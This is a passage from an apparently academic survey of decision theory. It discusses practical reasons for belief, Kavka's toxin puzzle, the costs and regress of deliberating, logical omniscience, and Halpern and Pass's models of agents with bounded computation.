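1. Something is a reason to believe that Lisbon is the capital of Spain only if a person could come to believe it for that reason, by deliberating about whether to believe it.
2. To settle whether to believe it, she has to settle whether it is true.
3. The $10,000 has no bearing on whether it is true.
4. So the $10,000 is not a reason to believe it.

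Hieronymi argues that believing that Lisbon is the capital means having settled for oneself whether it is, and that a reason for an attitude has to bear on the question the attitude settles. The money bears on a different question, whether it would be good to have the belief. Answering that question would lead the woman only to believe that the belief is worth having, or to intend to acquire it.

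Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, rejects the division between belief and action. She argues that if it is rational to wear a raincoat exactly when doing so maximises expected value, the same is true of believing something. She calls this principle Equal Treatment. On this view, the woman should believe that Lisbon is the capital of Spain if she can, and not just take the pill.

In her later paper *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard argues that her view is simpler because it uses one theory for both action and belief. She also thinks it gives better advice in particular cases. Suppose a patient is more likely to recover if she believes, against the evidence, that she will. Evidentialists have to say that she shouldn't believe it. They might suggest that she act as if she will recover, without believing it, but we can suppose that only a real belief would help.

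This case differs from the jump over the chasm, where the man's certainty that he will succeed guarantees that he will. His evidence therefore supports his belief, and evidentialists can allow it. Suppose that the patient's belief raises her chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5. If she is certain that she will recover, she is still far more confident than her evidence warrants, so evidentialists cannot allow her belief.

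Rinard also argues that Kelly and Shah's position leads to impossible advice. Her argument applies to the woman with the pill:

1. She should take the pill.
2. She should not have the belief that the pill produces.
3. If she should do one thing and should do another, she should do both.
4. She should do something only if it is one of her options.

The first three premises imply that she should take the pill and not have the belief. The pill makes that impossible, so by the fourth premise it can't be what she should do. Rinard gives up the second premise. Her opponents could instead give up the third and compare the woman to someone who has promised one friend to attend a party and another friend to stay away. Such a person arguably ought to keep each promise, though she can't keep both. Rinard replies that the promiser ought to break one of them, and that conflicting advice is little use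 to anyone trying to decide what to believe.

Another way out is to say that the woman should take the pill, in a practical sense of "should", but should not have the belief, in an epistemic sense. Konek and Levinstein say something similar about Emily. They accept that no one can both perform the best act and be in the best state, and regard this as a conflict between practical and epistemic rationality. Rinard can accept an epistemic "should" if it has no more bearing on what people should believe, all things considered, than the rules of etiquette might have. If it does bear on what they should believe, but not on what they should do, the conflict returns. Practical considerations might slightly favour taking the pill, while the evidence weighs heavily against the belief.

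To answer those who say that people should only *try* to believe, Rinard imagines two mines in which hundreds of miners are trapped. A billionaire will rescue the miners in each mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. Neither captain has any evidence either way. Both try to believe it, but only Captain Merriweather succeeds, and everyone in Captain Bellwether's mine dies. Rinard thinks the view gets this case backwards, because it implies that Bellwether has done everything right while Merriweather has a belief he shouldn't have.

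The example is less persuasive if both captains tried equally hard. On the account of options in the previous section, neither could choose to believe, only to try, because neither could be sure that his attempt would work. Merriweather was luckier, and we can be glad that he formed the belief without thinking that he chose better. Rinard rejects such narrow accounts of options because something outside a person's control can always interfere, even with forming an intention. That is true, but a captain who knows that he may fail still has to consider both outcomes before deciding whether to try.

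Shah's second step fails if people can base beliefs on payoffs, as Rinard argues they can. She mentions imaginary creatures who can believe things at will, as easily as humans picture a tomato, and suggests that people might learn to do it. But she doesn't claim to have an argument that should convince a committed evidentialist, and she thinks evidentialists don't have one that should convince their committed opponents. She was once an evidentialist, and she suspects that giving up the view takes something like a gestalt shift.

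The two sides agree about most ordinary beliefs. True beliefs help people get what they want, so on Rinard's view, evidence usually gives them a practical reason to believe. Miriam McCormick has a similar view, according to Syndicate's discussion of her book *Believing Against the Evidence*. She accepts that people should normally follow the evidence, but thinks this is because truth has practical value. *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) classifies her as a moderate pragmatist, someone who holds that both evidence and payoffs can be reasons for belief. Moderate pragmatists then have to explain how to weigh the two, for instance how much money it takes to outweigh a reliable map of Spain.

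Evidentialists can also reply to the charge that they treat belief as a special case. *Evidentialism doesn’t make an exception for belief* defends a uniform theory on which every attitude should be judged by the right kind of reasons for it, which for beliefs are evidence. If this is correct, a reward for having some other attitude should also be the wrong kind of reason for that attitude.

### The toxin puzzle

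In 1983 Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention. If he does, the money will be in his account in the morning, hours before it is time to drink, and he can keep it without drinking the toxin.

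Suppose the money is worth 100 to him and the illness costs him 5:

| | Drinks the toxin | Doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to at midnight | 95 | 100 |
| Didn't intend to | −5 | 0 |

Intending to drink makes him better off by 100 whether or not he drinks, and not drinking makes him better off by 5 whatever he intended. He would therefore like to intend to drink and then not do it. But he can see tonight that he will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon, since by then he will either have the money or not. He therefore expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how he can intend to do something he is sure he won't do. The rules forbid him to use hypnosis or to give himself a reason to drink by betting a friend that he will.

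Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever it would benefit them to intend, because their intentions depend on their reasons for acting. Hieronymi's account implies the same conclusion. On her account, someone who intends to drink the toxin has settled the question of whether to drink it, and the million dollars bears only on whether the intention would be good to have.

David Gauthier argued instead that it is rational to carry out a plan such as drinking as long as one does better by adopting it and following it through than by not adopting it at all. The man gets 95 if he adopts the plan and carries it out, and 0 if he never adopts it. If he accepts Gauthier's view, he can expect to drink, and so can form the intention and win the money. Michael Bratman objected that by the afternoon the money is no longer at stake. The man can then decide only whether to be ill, and it seems perverse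 to choose illness for the sake of a plan that has already won him the money.

The puzzle is also a problem for Equal Treatment, which Rinard thinks could naturally extend to anything that is an option. If intending to drink is an option for the man, he should tonight intend to drink, and tomorrow he should not drink. By her own third premise he should then do both, which seems impossible for someone who foresees that he won't drink. Her followers could agree with Gauthier that he should drink, or say that intending to drink isn't an option for a clear-sighted man. If they say the latter, they must accept that what a person can intend depends on what he has reason to do.

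Deception would make the task easier. Suppose a pill could convince the man until morning that he must drink the toxin to keep the money. At midnight he could then intend to drink it, and at breakfast he could change his mind. He would get the full 100, but only by having a false belief at midnight, like the investor who doesn't know that her optimism is a bias.

Unlike beliefs and intentions, some states of mind can be adopted for their rewards. A man can picture the sea to calm himself without believing that it is in front of him or intending to go there, so the calm is a good reason to picture it. But to be calmed by the thought that his debts are paid, he has to believe that they are, and the calm this belief would bring is not evidence that it is true.

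## Thinking as one option among others

A man may picture the sea to calm himself, but people more often choose to think about something in the hope of making a better decision. Thinking takes time and effort, so it seems they should weigh it against acting at once, as they would weigh any two options. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz sets out an argument that thinking is never the best option. His agent can go Left, go Right, or Calculate, which means working out the expected utility of each direction and then taking the better one. If calculating itself reduces utility at all, at least one of Left and Right has a higher expected utility than Calculate.

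### The case against calculating

Suppose a walker comes to a fork. The left path follows a cliff with fine views, and the right path leads to a village pub. She thinks it 60 per cent likely that the afternoon will be bright. The cliff is worth 10 to her if it is bright and 0 if it is dark, and the pub is worth 2 if it is bright and 9 if it is dark. Going left has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and going right has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8.

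Now suppose that sitting down to calculate would cost her 0.5, whichever way she then went, and that it would make no other difference to her afternoon. She doesn't know what she would conclude, and gives each result a probability of 0.5. Calculating can then turn out in four ways:

| Weather and conclusion | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, and she concludes "Left" | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Dark, and she concludes "Left" | 0.2 | −0.5 |
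| Bright, and she concludes "Right" | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Dark, and she concludes "Right" | 0.2 | 8.5 |

The average is 4.9, so she should go left at once. To see why this happens whatever the numbers, let B and D be the bright and dark states, let CL and CR be the two possible results of calculating, and let c be the cost. BL is the outcome of going left when it is bright, and so on. Then

EU(Calculate) = P(B & CL) × (u(BL) − c) + P(D & CL) × (u(DL) − c) + P(B & CR) × (u(BR) − c) + P(D & CR) × (u(DR) − c)

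If the result of calculating is independent of the weather, P(B & CL) equals P(B) × P(CL), and the same goes for the other three. Collecting the terms gives

EU(Calculate) = P(CL) × (EU(Left) − c) + P(CR) × (EU(Right) − c)

With the walker's numbers this is 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 4.3 = 4.9. An average of two figures can't exceed the larger, and the deduction for calculating has already lowered both. So calculating is always worse than taking the better path, though it may be better than taking the other, as it is here.

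The derivation assumes that the walker's conclusion is independent of the weather. This usually holds, because her own probabilities and utilities determine what she will conclude, and these are the same whether the afternoon will be bright or dark. A forecast, by contrast, is more likely to predict rain if rain is coming, which is why checking one was worth 1.8 to the walker with the umbrella. If the walker at the fork would conclude "Left" with probability 0.8 on bright afternoons and 0.2 on dark ones, calculating would be worth about 7.4 and she should do it. But combining figures she already has doesn't make her a better judge of the weather. Schwarz thinks there may be exceptions, but that they would be highly unusual.

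The derivation also depends on the disutility of calculating. Some people, such as chess players, enjoy working things out. If the walker got more than 0.6 in pleasure from doing the sum, calculating would be worth more than 6 and would be her best option. But she would then be calculating for its own sake rather than to help her choose a path.

### Comparing ways of deciding

Most people think it is sometimes worth working out what to do, so the argument has probably gone wrong somewhere. Perhaps Calculate doesn't belong on the same list as Left and Right, because those are acts and calculating is a way of choosing between acts. Schwarz calls such ways of choosing process options. Others include trusting one's instinct and comparing only the worst that could happen on each path. If the walker has to use some process, she should compare Calculate with the other processes.

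Suppose her instinct is no better than a coin toss. Trusting it is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 5.4, while calculating leads her to the better path, the left one, and is worth 5.5, so she should calculate. If her instinct picks the left path 70 per cent of the time, trusting it is worth 5.64 and she shouldn't calculate. Calculating is easier to justify when more is at stake. If the paths differed by 12 instead of 1.2, it would be worthwhile unless her instinct was right more than about 96 per cent of the time. These results are sensible, and Joseph Halpern's models, in which an agent has to choose an algorithm before she acts, give similar ones.

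Schwarz doubts that the walker has to choose a process before she can choose a path. If she did, she would presumably have to choose a process for choosing that process, and so on forever. Since people do make decisions, the regress must stop somewhere. If she can choose a process without first choosing how to choose it, it is unclear why she can't choose the left path in the same way. At a real fork, a person can go left, go right or sit down and calculate. She may go left by instinct or sit down out of habit.

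Schwarz's doubt fits the earlier definition of an option as something an agent can bring about by deciding to. The walker can decide to go left. She will reach that decision through some process in her mind, but it doesn't follow that she decided to use that process.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

Ryle raised a similar regress about acts of will. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes the regress for decisions with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first her options are sums of money. But she could think about the question in several ways, so ways of deciding belong among her options too. She could also think about which of those ways to use, and each further addition seems as justified as the first. People do stop at some point, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to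 be explaining what makes it rational to stop.

An infinite regress isn't always a fault in a theory. Game theorists often assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that she knows them, and so on without end, and they don't conclude that games are impossible. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) uses this example against Ryle and proposes that a regress of decisions is harmless if the recommendation stays the same from some level upwards.

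Mongin then describes a case in which the regress never settles. A firm needs a rule for how much to produce at each wage. It pays programmers the same wage to find the rule, and a rule costs more the more different decisions it includes. Suppose the best rule, ignoring this cost, is to make 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. If wages are low, the rule "always make 100" gives the same output at a lower cost. But the firm then needs a second rule for picking the right simple rule at each wage. That rule also has two possible results, so a simpler one replaces it at the next level. The regress would settle only if the firm's best output were the same at every wage.

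Mongin concludes that it can be irrational to optimise, because someone who applies the principle to her own use of it may get a different answer each time. He grants that this depends on his assumptions, and that the regress would look quite different if the wage didn't affect the costs at every level. The example is also less alarming than it sounds, because if all simple rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at low wages whichever level it consults. Only the recommended rule keeps changing, and a walker who just wants to know which path to take could ignore a regress like that.

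In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) tries to show that the regress ends. He imagines an agent who can take $100 or the value of a complicated formula. The formula might pay nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can read the formula but doesn't know what it will pay, so working it out should be one of her options. She may not know how hard that would be, so looking for a book of algorithms should be another option, and she may be unsure about the book too. Lipman asks whether a list of options could include every way of resolving her uncertainty about anything on it.

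Adding levels one after another doesn't generally produce a complete list, even if there are infinitely many of them. A procedure can begin with a computation from the first level, continue with one from the second, then one from the third, and so on. Because it uses computations from every level, no level contains it. Lipman therefore adds it at a new level beyond all the finite ones and continues from there. He proves that the list eventually stops growing if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much one computation can reveal.

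The economist, not the agent, works through these levels to describe the agent's situation completely. Lipman argues that the economist can then assume that the agent picks whatever looks best to her, since it is hard to see why she would pick anything else. His proof gives no method for constructing the list, and it takes as given how good each option looks to her before she has thought about it. It shows that a theorist can describe an agent with limited reasoning ability as optimising without contradiction, but not that she will choose well. His list also supports Schwarz on one point, since it includes both going left and calculating, with immediate action counted as a procedure that involves no computation.

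Others have tried to stop the regress by asking less of the agent. Elster proposed that at some level people should stop deliberating and settle for an option that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. For example, a traveller might book the first hotel room she finds for under $150 within five miles of her conference. Thorstad objects that she still has to set these limits, and people often think about how to set them, so satisficing doesn't remove the higher-level decisions.

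Thorstad also criticises the common view that an action is rational if it results from a rational way of deciding. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Their answer is irrational, and so is the reasoning that led to it. But it may have been rational not to check, since checking every quick answer would waste a great deal of effort. The common view would then imply that the answer is rational too, because it resulted from a rational decision not to check.

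Thorstad therefore assesses each level separately. An action is rational if no other action has more expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way of deciding has more. People face only the levels where they have options, which may be just the first few. If thinking about how to think about how to think would take more effort than it is worth, the rational choice at that level is to do nothing.

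This explains why nobody has to solve infinitely many problems before acting, but not what the walker should do at the fork. Left is the best action, and Calculate may be the best way of deciding, but she can't both set off immediately and stop to calculate. To choose between them, she has to compare options from different levels, and Schwarz's argument is about that comparison.

### Already knowing the answer

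The walker knew how likely a bright afternoon was and what each outcome was worth to her. These facts imply that Left is worth 6 and Right 4.8, yet she gave only an even chance to the conclusion that she should go left. This conflicts with standard probability theory, which assumes that anyone who is certain of some facts is also certain of everything that follows from them. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience.

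A logically omniscient walker would give CL a probability of 1. Calculating would then be worth 5.5, because she would lose 0.5 by working out something she already knew. Schwarz points out that a perfectly rational agent would never calculate anything, though people sometimes imagine that she would always be calculating expected utilities.

When we ask whether it is worth calculating, we have in mind people who don't already know the result. Schwarz sees two ways to describe them. They may not know their own probabilities and utilities, but then it is unclear how they could use these in a calculation. Or their probabilities may be incoherent, because they haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know. He argues that we then can't assume they ought to maximise expected utility, since the theory was meant for coherent agents.

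Savage raised the problem in 1967, in a passage that Lipman quotes at the start of his paper. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation costs more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that "would entail paradox".

Suppose someone can pay $1.50 for a ticket that wins $10 if the billionth decimal digit of pi is 7. Most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, which makes the ticket worth $1, and would turn it down. If she could find out the digit first, she would have a 0.1 chance of gaining $8.50, so she should be willing to spend up to 85 cents on finding out. This advice is sensible, but it relies on her giving each digit a probability of 0.1. Standard decision theory doesn't allow that, because only one of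 the digits is logically possible and she is required to give that one a probability of 1.

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year. He proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person has worked out. She can then give "the digit is 7" a positive probability until she discovers that it is false. Her probability changes when she does the computation, although she has observed nothing new about the world. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, had a similar idea and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". In chess, one of his examples, the rules already determine whether a position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play, but a player's estimate of her chances changes as she analyses the position.

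Lipman's model works the same way, and he credits Hacking with the first discussion of the approach. The agent who can choose the formula treats "the number is prime" and "the number isn't prime" as two states of the world, although one of them is impossible. If she thinks them equally likely, the formula is worth $100 on average, the same as the sure payment. If she could pay $10 to find out whether the number is prime, she would end up with 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 − 10 = $140 on average. Computing is worthwhile because its result depends on which state is actual, so the independence assumption is false.

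The same can be true at the fork. Suppose the walker realises that one path has an expected utility of 6 for her and the other 4.8, but hasn't worked out which is which. Either path is then worth 5.4 to her, and calculating is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. The original comparison gave Left a value of 6, which she could know only by doing the calculation she was deciding whether to do.

This seems the best reply to the argument, but it leaves open what rationality requires of such a walker. If she may overlook some consequences of what she knows, which ones must she notice? Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, worked towards a set of axioms for agents like her. Such agents may break rules that seem obvious for coherent ones. An entry in DRMacIver's online notebook gives an example based on problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. One illustration is scheduling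 a university's exams so that no student has two at once. Suppose someone can have:

1. $10 for certain,
2. $11 if one particular timetable has no clashes, or
3. $12 if any timetable has no clashes.

Checking one timetable takes a moment, but searching through all the possible ones would take years. The third offer is better than the second, because it pays more whenever the second pays anything. If she checks the timetable in the second offer and finds no clashes, she prefers that offer to the first. But given only the first and third, she takes the first, a certain $10, because a search isn't worth the trouble, and so her choices seem to form a cycle.

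The circle may be only apparent. The second offer draws her attention to a timetable she could have checked all along but had no reason to single out. After checking it, she knows that a timetable without clashes exists, and she would take the $12 even if the second offer were withdrawn. Her preferences have changed because she has thought of something new. A logically omniscient agent would have known about the timetable from the start.

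### Predicting one's own choice

The argument against calculating also assumes that the walker has a probability for her own choice, since P(CL) is the probability that she will conclude that she should go left and then do so. Some philosophers deny that people can have probabilities for the acts they are deliberating about. Wolfgang Spohn made this a principle of decision theory in 1977, and Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction. Both therefore reject the part of Jeffrey's theory that assigns probabilities to acts.

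One of their arguments concerns bets. If the walker gives going left a probability of 0.5, she should think $5 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if she goes left. But once she has the ticket, she can go left and collect the $10, so if she doesn't much mind which path she takes, she should be willing to pay almost $10 for the ticket. The price she would pay therefore shows what she wants to do, not how likely she thinks she is to do it.

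Levi also argued that predicting her own choice would leave her nothing to decide. Suppose she is certain that she will choose rationally and has worked out that the left path is better. She should then be certain that she won't go right. But Levi held that if going right isn't a serious possibility for her, it isn't one of her options, so she has nothing to compare with going left.

Alan Hájek replied in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016), which defends assigning probabilities to one's own options. The argument from bets seems to show only that betting is a poor way to measure some probabilities. The debtor can assign a probability to thinking about her debts tonight, even though offering her a bet on it would change that probability. As for Levi's argument, being sure that one won't do something is different from being unable to do it. The walker may be certain that she won't step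 off the cliff and still be able to do so.

An agent may even need these probabilities to make a good decision. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses a case by Andy Egan in which a woman is aiming a gun at a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She has a 0.3 chance of having a brain lesion that would make her miss. People with the lesion shoot 70 per cent of the time, while people without it shoot 10 per cent of the time and never miss.

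At first, shooting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than not shooting. But as she becomes inclined to shoot, she gets evidence that she has the lesion. If she were certain that she would shoot, her probability for the lesion would be 0.75 and the expected utility of shooting would be −5, so not shooting would look better. If she were certain that she wouldn't shoot, her probability for the lesion would be 0.125 and the expected utility of shooting would be 7.5, so shooting would look better.

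Joyce argues that the agent shouldn't act on the first figure, because it leaves out what she has since learned about her inclinations. She should keep revising her probabilities until thinking about what she is likely to do no longer changes them. At that point she gives the lesion a probability of 0.5, both options are worth 0, and she may rationally take either. Joyce thinks the agent's probability for shooting is a prediction while she is deliberating, but then comes to represent how strongly she is motivated to shoot.

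If Levi and Spohn are right, the walker can't give calculating a single expected utility, but this doesn't make it a better option. On the original numbers, she gets 5.5 if she calculates and goes left, and 4.3 if she calculates and goes right. Both are less than the 6 she gets by going left at once, so she can rule out calculating without knowing how likely she is to go either way afterward. Levi and Spohn might also allow her to predict what she will do after calculating, because she isn't making that choice yet.

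### Thinking of new options

So far the walker has had only two paths to consider, but while she sits at the fork she might remember a track through the woods that leads to both the cliff and the pub. Igor Douven pointed out in 2002 that decision theorists usually treat the agent's options as given, whereas in real life she often has to decide whether to keep looking for more. When the value of further thought lies in finding a new option, a fixed list of options can't account for it.

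Schwarz's derivation doesn't cover this kind of thinking, because Calculate can lead only to Left or Right. Suppose the walker has a 0.2 chance of thinking of a route worth 10, and thinking lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5, as before. If nothing comes to mind, she goes left. Thinking is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 − 0.5 = 6.3, which is more than the 6 she gets by going left at once, even though she already knows which of the two paths is better.

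It is hard to say where the 0.2 and the 10 could come from. She can't work out the expected utility of a route she hasn't thought of, just as nobody can compare a thought with others before having it. She can assess only the attempt to find a route, and she has to do that from experience of similar situations. If she often remembers a better route when she stops to think, she has some reason to stop now. On these numbers, she should set off to the left if the chance of finding a better route is less than one in eight. In an unfamiliar place, she may have no good way of telling whether the chance is that low.

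## Choosing a procedure for thinking

A hiker who often comes to unfamiliar forks could decide in advance to spend one minute at each looking for a better route and then follow her first instinct. She would be choosing a procedure, and her thoughts at each fork would be among its consequences. Computer scientists and economists have developed theories of such choices. Some rank whole procedures and others rank single steps of thinking, but none requires an agent to compare thoughts before having them.

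### Machines as options

Halpern and Pass (2010), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, take an agent's options to be Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs. Each machine starts from the information the agent has and outputs an action. In their main example, the agent sees a number below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) and has to report whether it is prime. She can also pass. The model has eight components:

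| Component | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states, which cover whatever the agent is unsure of | Whether the number is prime, and how each machine would behave |
| T | The agent's possible types, meaning the information she starts with | The number |
| A | The actions | "Prime", "not prime" and "pass" |
| Pr | Her probability for each pair of state and type | Her beliefs about the number and the machines |
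| 𝓜 | The machines she can choose from | Various tests for primality |
| C | The complexity function, which gives the cost of a run | 0 if the machine finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million), otherwise 10 |
| O | The output function, which gives the action a machine outputs | The machine's answer |
| u | Her utility, which depends on state, type, action and complexity | 10 − C for a right answer, 1 − C for a pass |

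The expected utility of a machine M is a sum over all pairs of state and type:

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

Suppose the agent has a machine that is always right but has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. Running it is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (10 − 10), or about 6.7. Passing at once is worth 1, so she should run the machine. If its chance of finishing in time were p, running it would be worth 10p, and she should pass only if p were below 0.1. A machine that runs the same test but passes just before the deadline if the test hasn't finished is better, at 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7.

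The best machine also depends on which numbers the agent expects to see. Suppose she loses 10 for a wrong answer. Only about 4 per cent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if every number is equally likely, a machine that always outputs "not prime" earns her more than 9 on average. She would then gain less than 1 from learning a fast and reliable test. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the same machine earns her nothing on average. Her best option may then be little better than passing, so she could gain nearly 9 from learning a good test.

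### States in which false mathematics is true

Suppose the number is 2,147,483,647, which is prime. The best machine for this number outputs "prime" immediately, and an agent who knew all the mathematical facts would choose it without testing anything. The modeller can avoid this by having the agent choose a machine before she sees the number. But someone who has already seen the number may also have good reason to test it. To represent her, Halpern and Pass, like Lipman, include states in which 2,147,483,647 isn't prime. Because a machine's running time is also a mathematical fact, they include states in which a machine that really runs for a billion steps stops within a million. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman 2018) acknowledges that such states contradict the laws of mathematics, but says the model needs them to represent an agent's mistaken beliefs.

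It is not obvious that an agent who takes impossible states seriously should follow expected utility theory. But we can still represent her as maximising expected utility if her preferences among machines satisfy Savage's axioms. Each machine assigns an outcome to each state, just as Savage's acts do, and the axioms don't require the states to be mathematically possible.

However, one of the usual arguments for obeying the laws of probability is weaker here. Suppose the number is prime, but the agent gives "not prime" a probability of 0.5 and pays $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if the number isn't prime. She is certain to lose her money. Her willingness to accept a sure loss, which philosophers often treat as a sign of irrationality, may show only that she hasn't done a long calculation. The seller can't exploit her deliberately unless he has done the calculation himself.

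The model also places no limit on her mathematical mistakes. She could assign a probability of 0.9 to 91 being prime, although 91 is 7 × 13, and a machine that outputs "prime" would then maximize her expected utility. She can use expected utility theory to work out which machine fits her beliefs, but she needs some other theory to judge which mathematical beliefs are reasonable.

She also has to find the best machine. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) don't count the effort of this search. They consider that appropriate for people with enough experience to know how each machine behaves. Anyone else still faces the regress of deciding how to decide. They suggest an inexperienced agent could start with a few machines she understands, one of which is "thinking". Running it would give her new machines to choose from or better estimates of the ones she has, and at each point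 she would choose the option that looked best so far. They left developing this idea to future work.

### What the cost of computation explains

People tend to give early evidence more weight than late evidence, and once they are confident they may ignore new evidence altogether. Halpern and Pass show that this can be sensible when thinking takes effort, although psychologists call it a bias. In their example, an agent has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. She can read a series of equally reliable signals, but each takes some effort to absorb. As she becomes more confident, further signals are less likely to change her guess, and eventually they aren't worth reading.

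Suppose a person is choosing between two answers by reading signals, each of which is right 80 per cent of the time. Each signal she reads subtracts 0.05 from her payoff, and a correct guess adds 1. She does best to read until one answer is two signals ahead, when she is 94 per cent sure. Her payoff is then about 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 if she reads only one signal and 0.74 if she reads until one answer is three ahead. If the first two signals agree, she stops, even if the next ten would all have pointed the other way.

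The same policy can lead two people to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. For example, suppose two newspaper readers are following a trial. One starts 80 per cent sure that the defendant is guilty, and the other 80 per cent sure that he is innocent. The first report suggests guilt, and all the later ones suggest innocence. After the first report, the first reader is 94 per cent sure of guilt and stops reading. The second drops to 50 per cent, reads two more reports and stops when she is 94 per cent sure of innocence.

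The model also assigns value to information that standard theory seems to treat as worthless. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and she has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Her chance of opening the safe is one in 2²⁰, so trying is worth about 95 cents. If she learns the first 20 digits, she can try every way of completing the combination and is sure to get the money. Yet learning those digits doesn't change her probabilities for the secret number, so a calculation based only on those probabilities would give the digits no value.

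With enough freedom to choose the costs, a theorist could use this model to explain almost anything, which is a version of the emptiness objection to preferences about thoughts. Halpern and Pass grant that any computable strategy is optimal if the cost of switching to another is set high enough. But some of their explanations can be tested independently. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard theory predicts that people who play a known number of rounds will defect in every round, but in experiments they often cooperate.

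Halpern and Pass consider tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires keeping count of the rounds. With their payoffs, and with each round worth 10 per cent less than the one before, defecting in the last of 50 rounds gains only about 0.01. If keeping count lowers a player's payoff by at least that much, neither player can gain by departing from tit for tat. To test whether this explains cooperation, they suggest showing players how many rounds remain. If players then stop cooperating near the end, the effort of keeping count plausibly explains why they cooperate without that information.

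### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

A central result of game theory can also fail when using computation lowers a player's payoff. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has a Nash equilibrium if players can choose their moves at random. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3.

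Halpern and Pass consider a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always plays the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises. If Ann randomises in equilibrium, her expected payoff before the subtraction is an average of what rock, paper and scissors would each get her against Bob's strategy. At least one of these moves does as well as her mixture, so she would do better by at least 1 if she always played it. Ann therefore can't be randomising in equilibrium, and neither can Bob. But if each always plays a single move, at least one of them isn't winning and would do better to switch to the move that beats the other's. So the game has no equilibrium.

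The argument works however little randomising lowers a player's payoff compared with picking a fixed move. In the ordinary equilibrium, Ann does equally well with any move, so the slightest reduction is enough to make her stop randomising. But if the reduction is only 0.01, neither player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating from the ordinary equilibrium, and they may not bother.

The problem can arise even without a direct penalty for randomising. A machine that tosses a coin a fixed number of times can't produce a probability of exactly 1/3, because the number of possible sequences of heads and tails is a power of 2. It can come close, but if further steps reduce the player's payoff, there is again no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising carries no penalty, provided that players mix finitely many deterministic machines, have finitely many types,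 and face computable probabilities and payoffs.

Real players randomise badly. In a study of professional tennis cited by Halpern and Pass, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that servers switch between left and right too often. A server may be able to do better, but this would take up some of her concentration. Her opponent would also have to concentrate to detect the pattern, so her serves only need to look random to someone who is busy watching the ball. Players with unlimited computing power can't get by with moves that only look random. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), the randomness that players need for an equilibrium in a repeated zero-sum game grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

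### The value of one more step

A Turing machine specifies a procedure from beginning to end. Someone who is already thinking about a decision has a smaller choice to make, between thinking a little more and acting now. In 1989, Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, studied this choice for programs that play board games. The value of a computation c is the expected improvement in the final decision, minus the cost of computing:

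VOC(c) = E[maxₐ EU(a | r)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c)

Here r is the result of the computation and a ranges over the available actions. The formula resembles the one for the value of information, with a computation in place of an observation. For the walker who didn't know which of her two paths was better, calculating has a value of 6 − 5.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, where 5.4 is what she could expect from guessing.

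Suppose a program estimates that move A is worth 5 and move B is worth 4. Looking further ahead reduces the payoff by 0.1 and will change the estimate for B to 7 with probability 0.2, or to 3.25 with probability 0.8. The program would choose B in the first case and A in the second, for an expected payoff of 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4 before the reduction. Looking ahead therefore has a value of 5.4 − 5 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the new estimate for B could never exceed 5, looking ahead would have a value of −0.1, however much the program learned about B.

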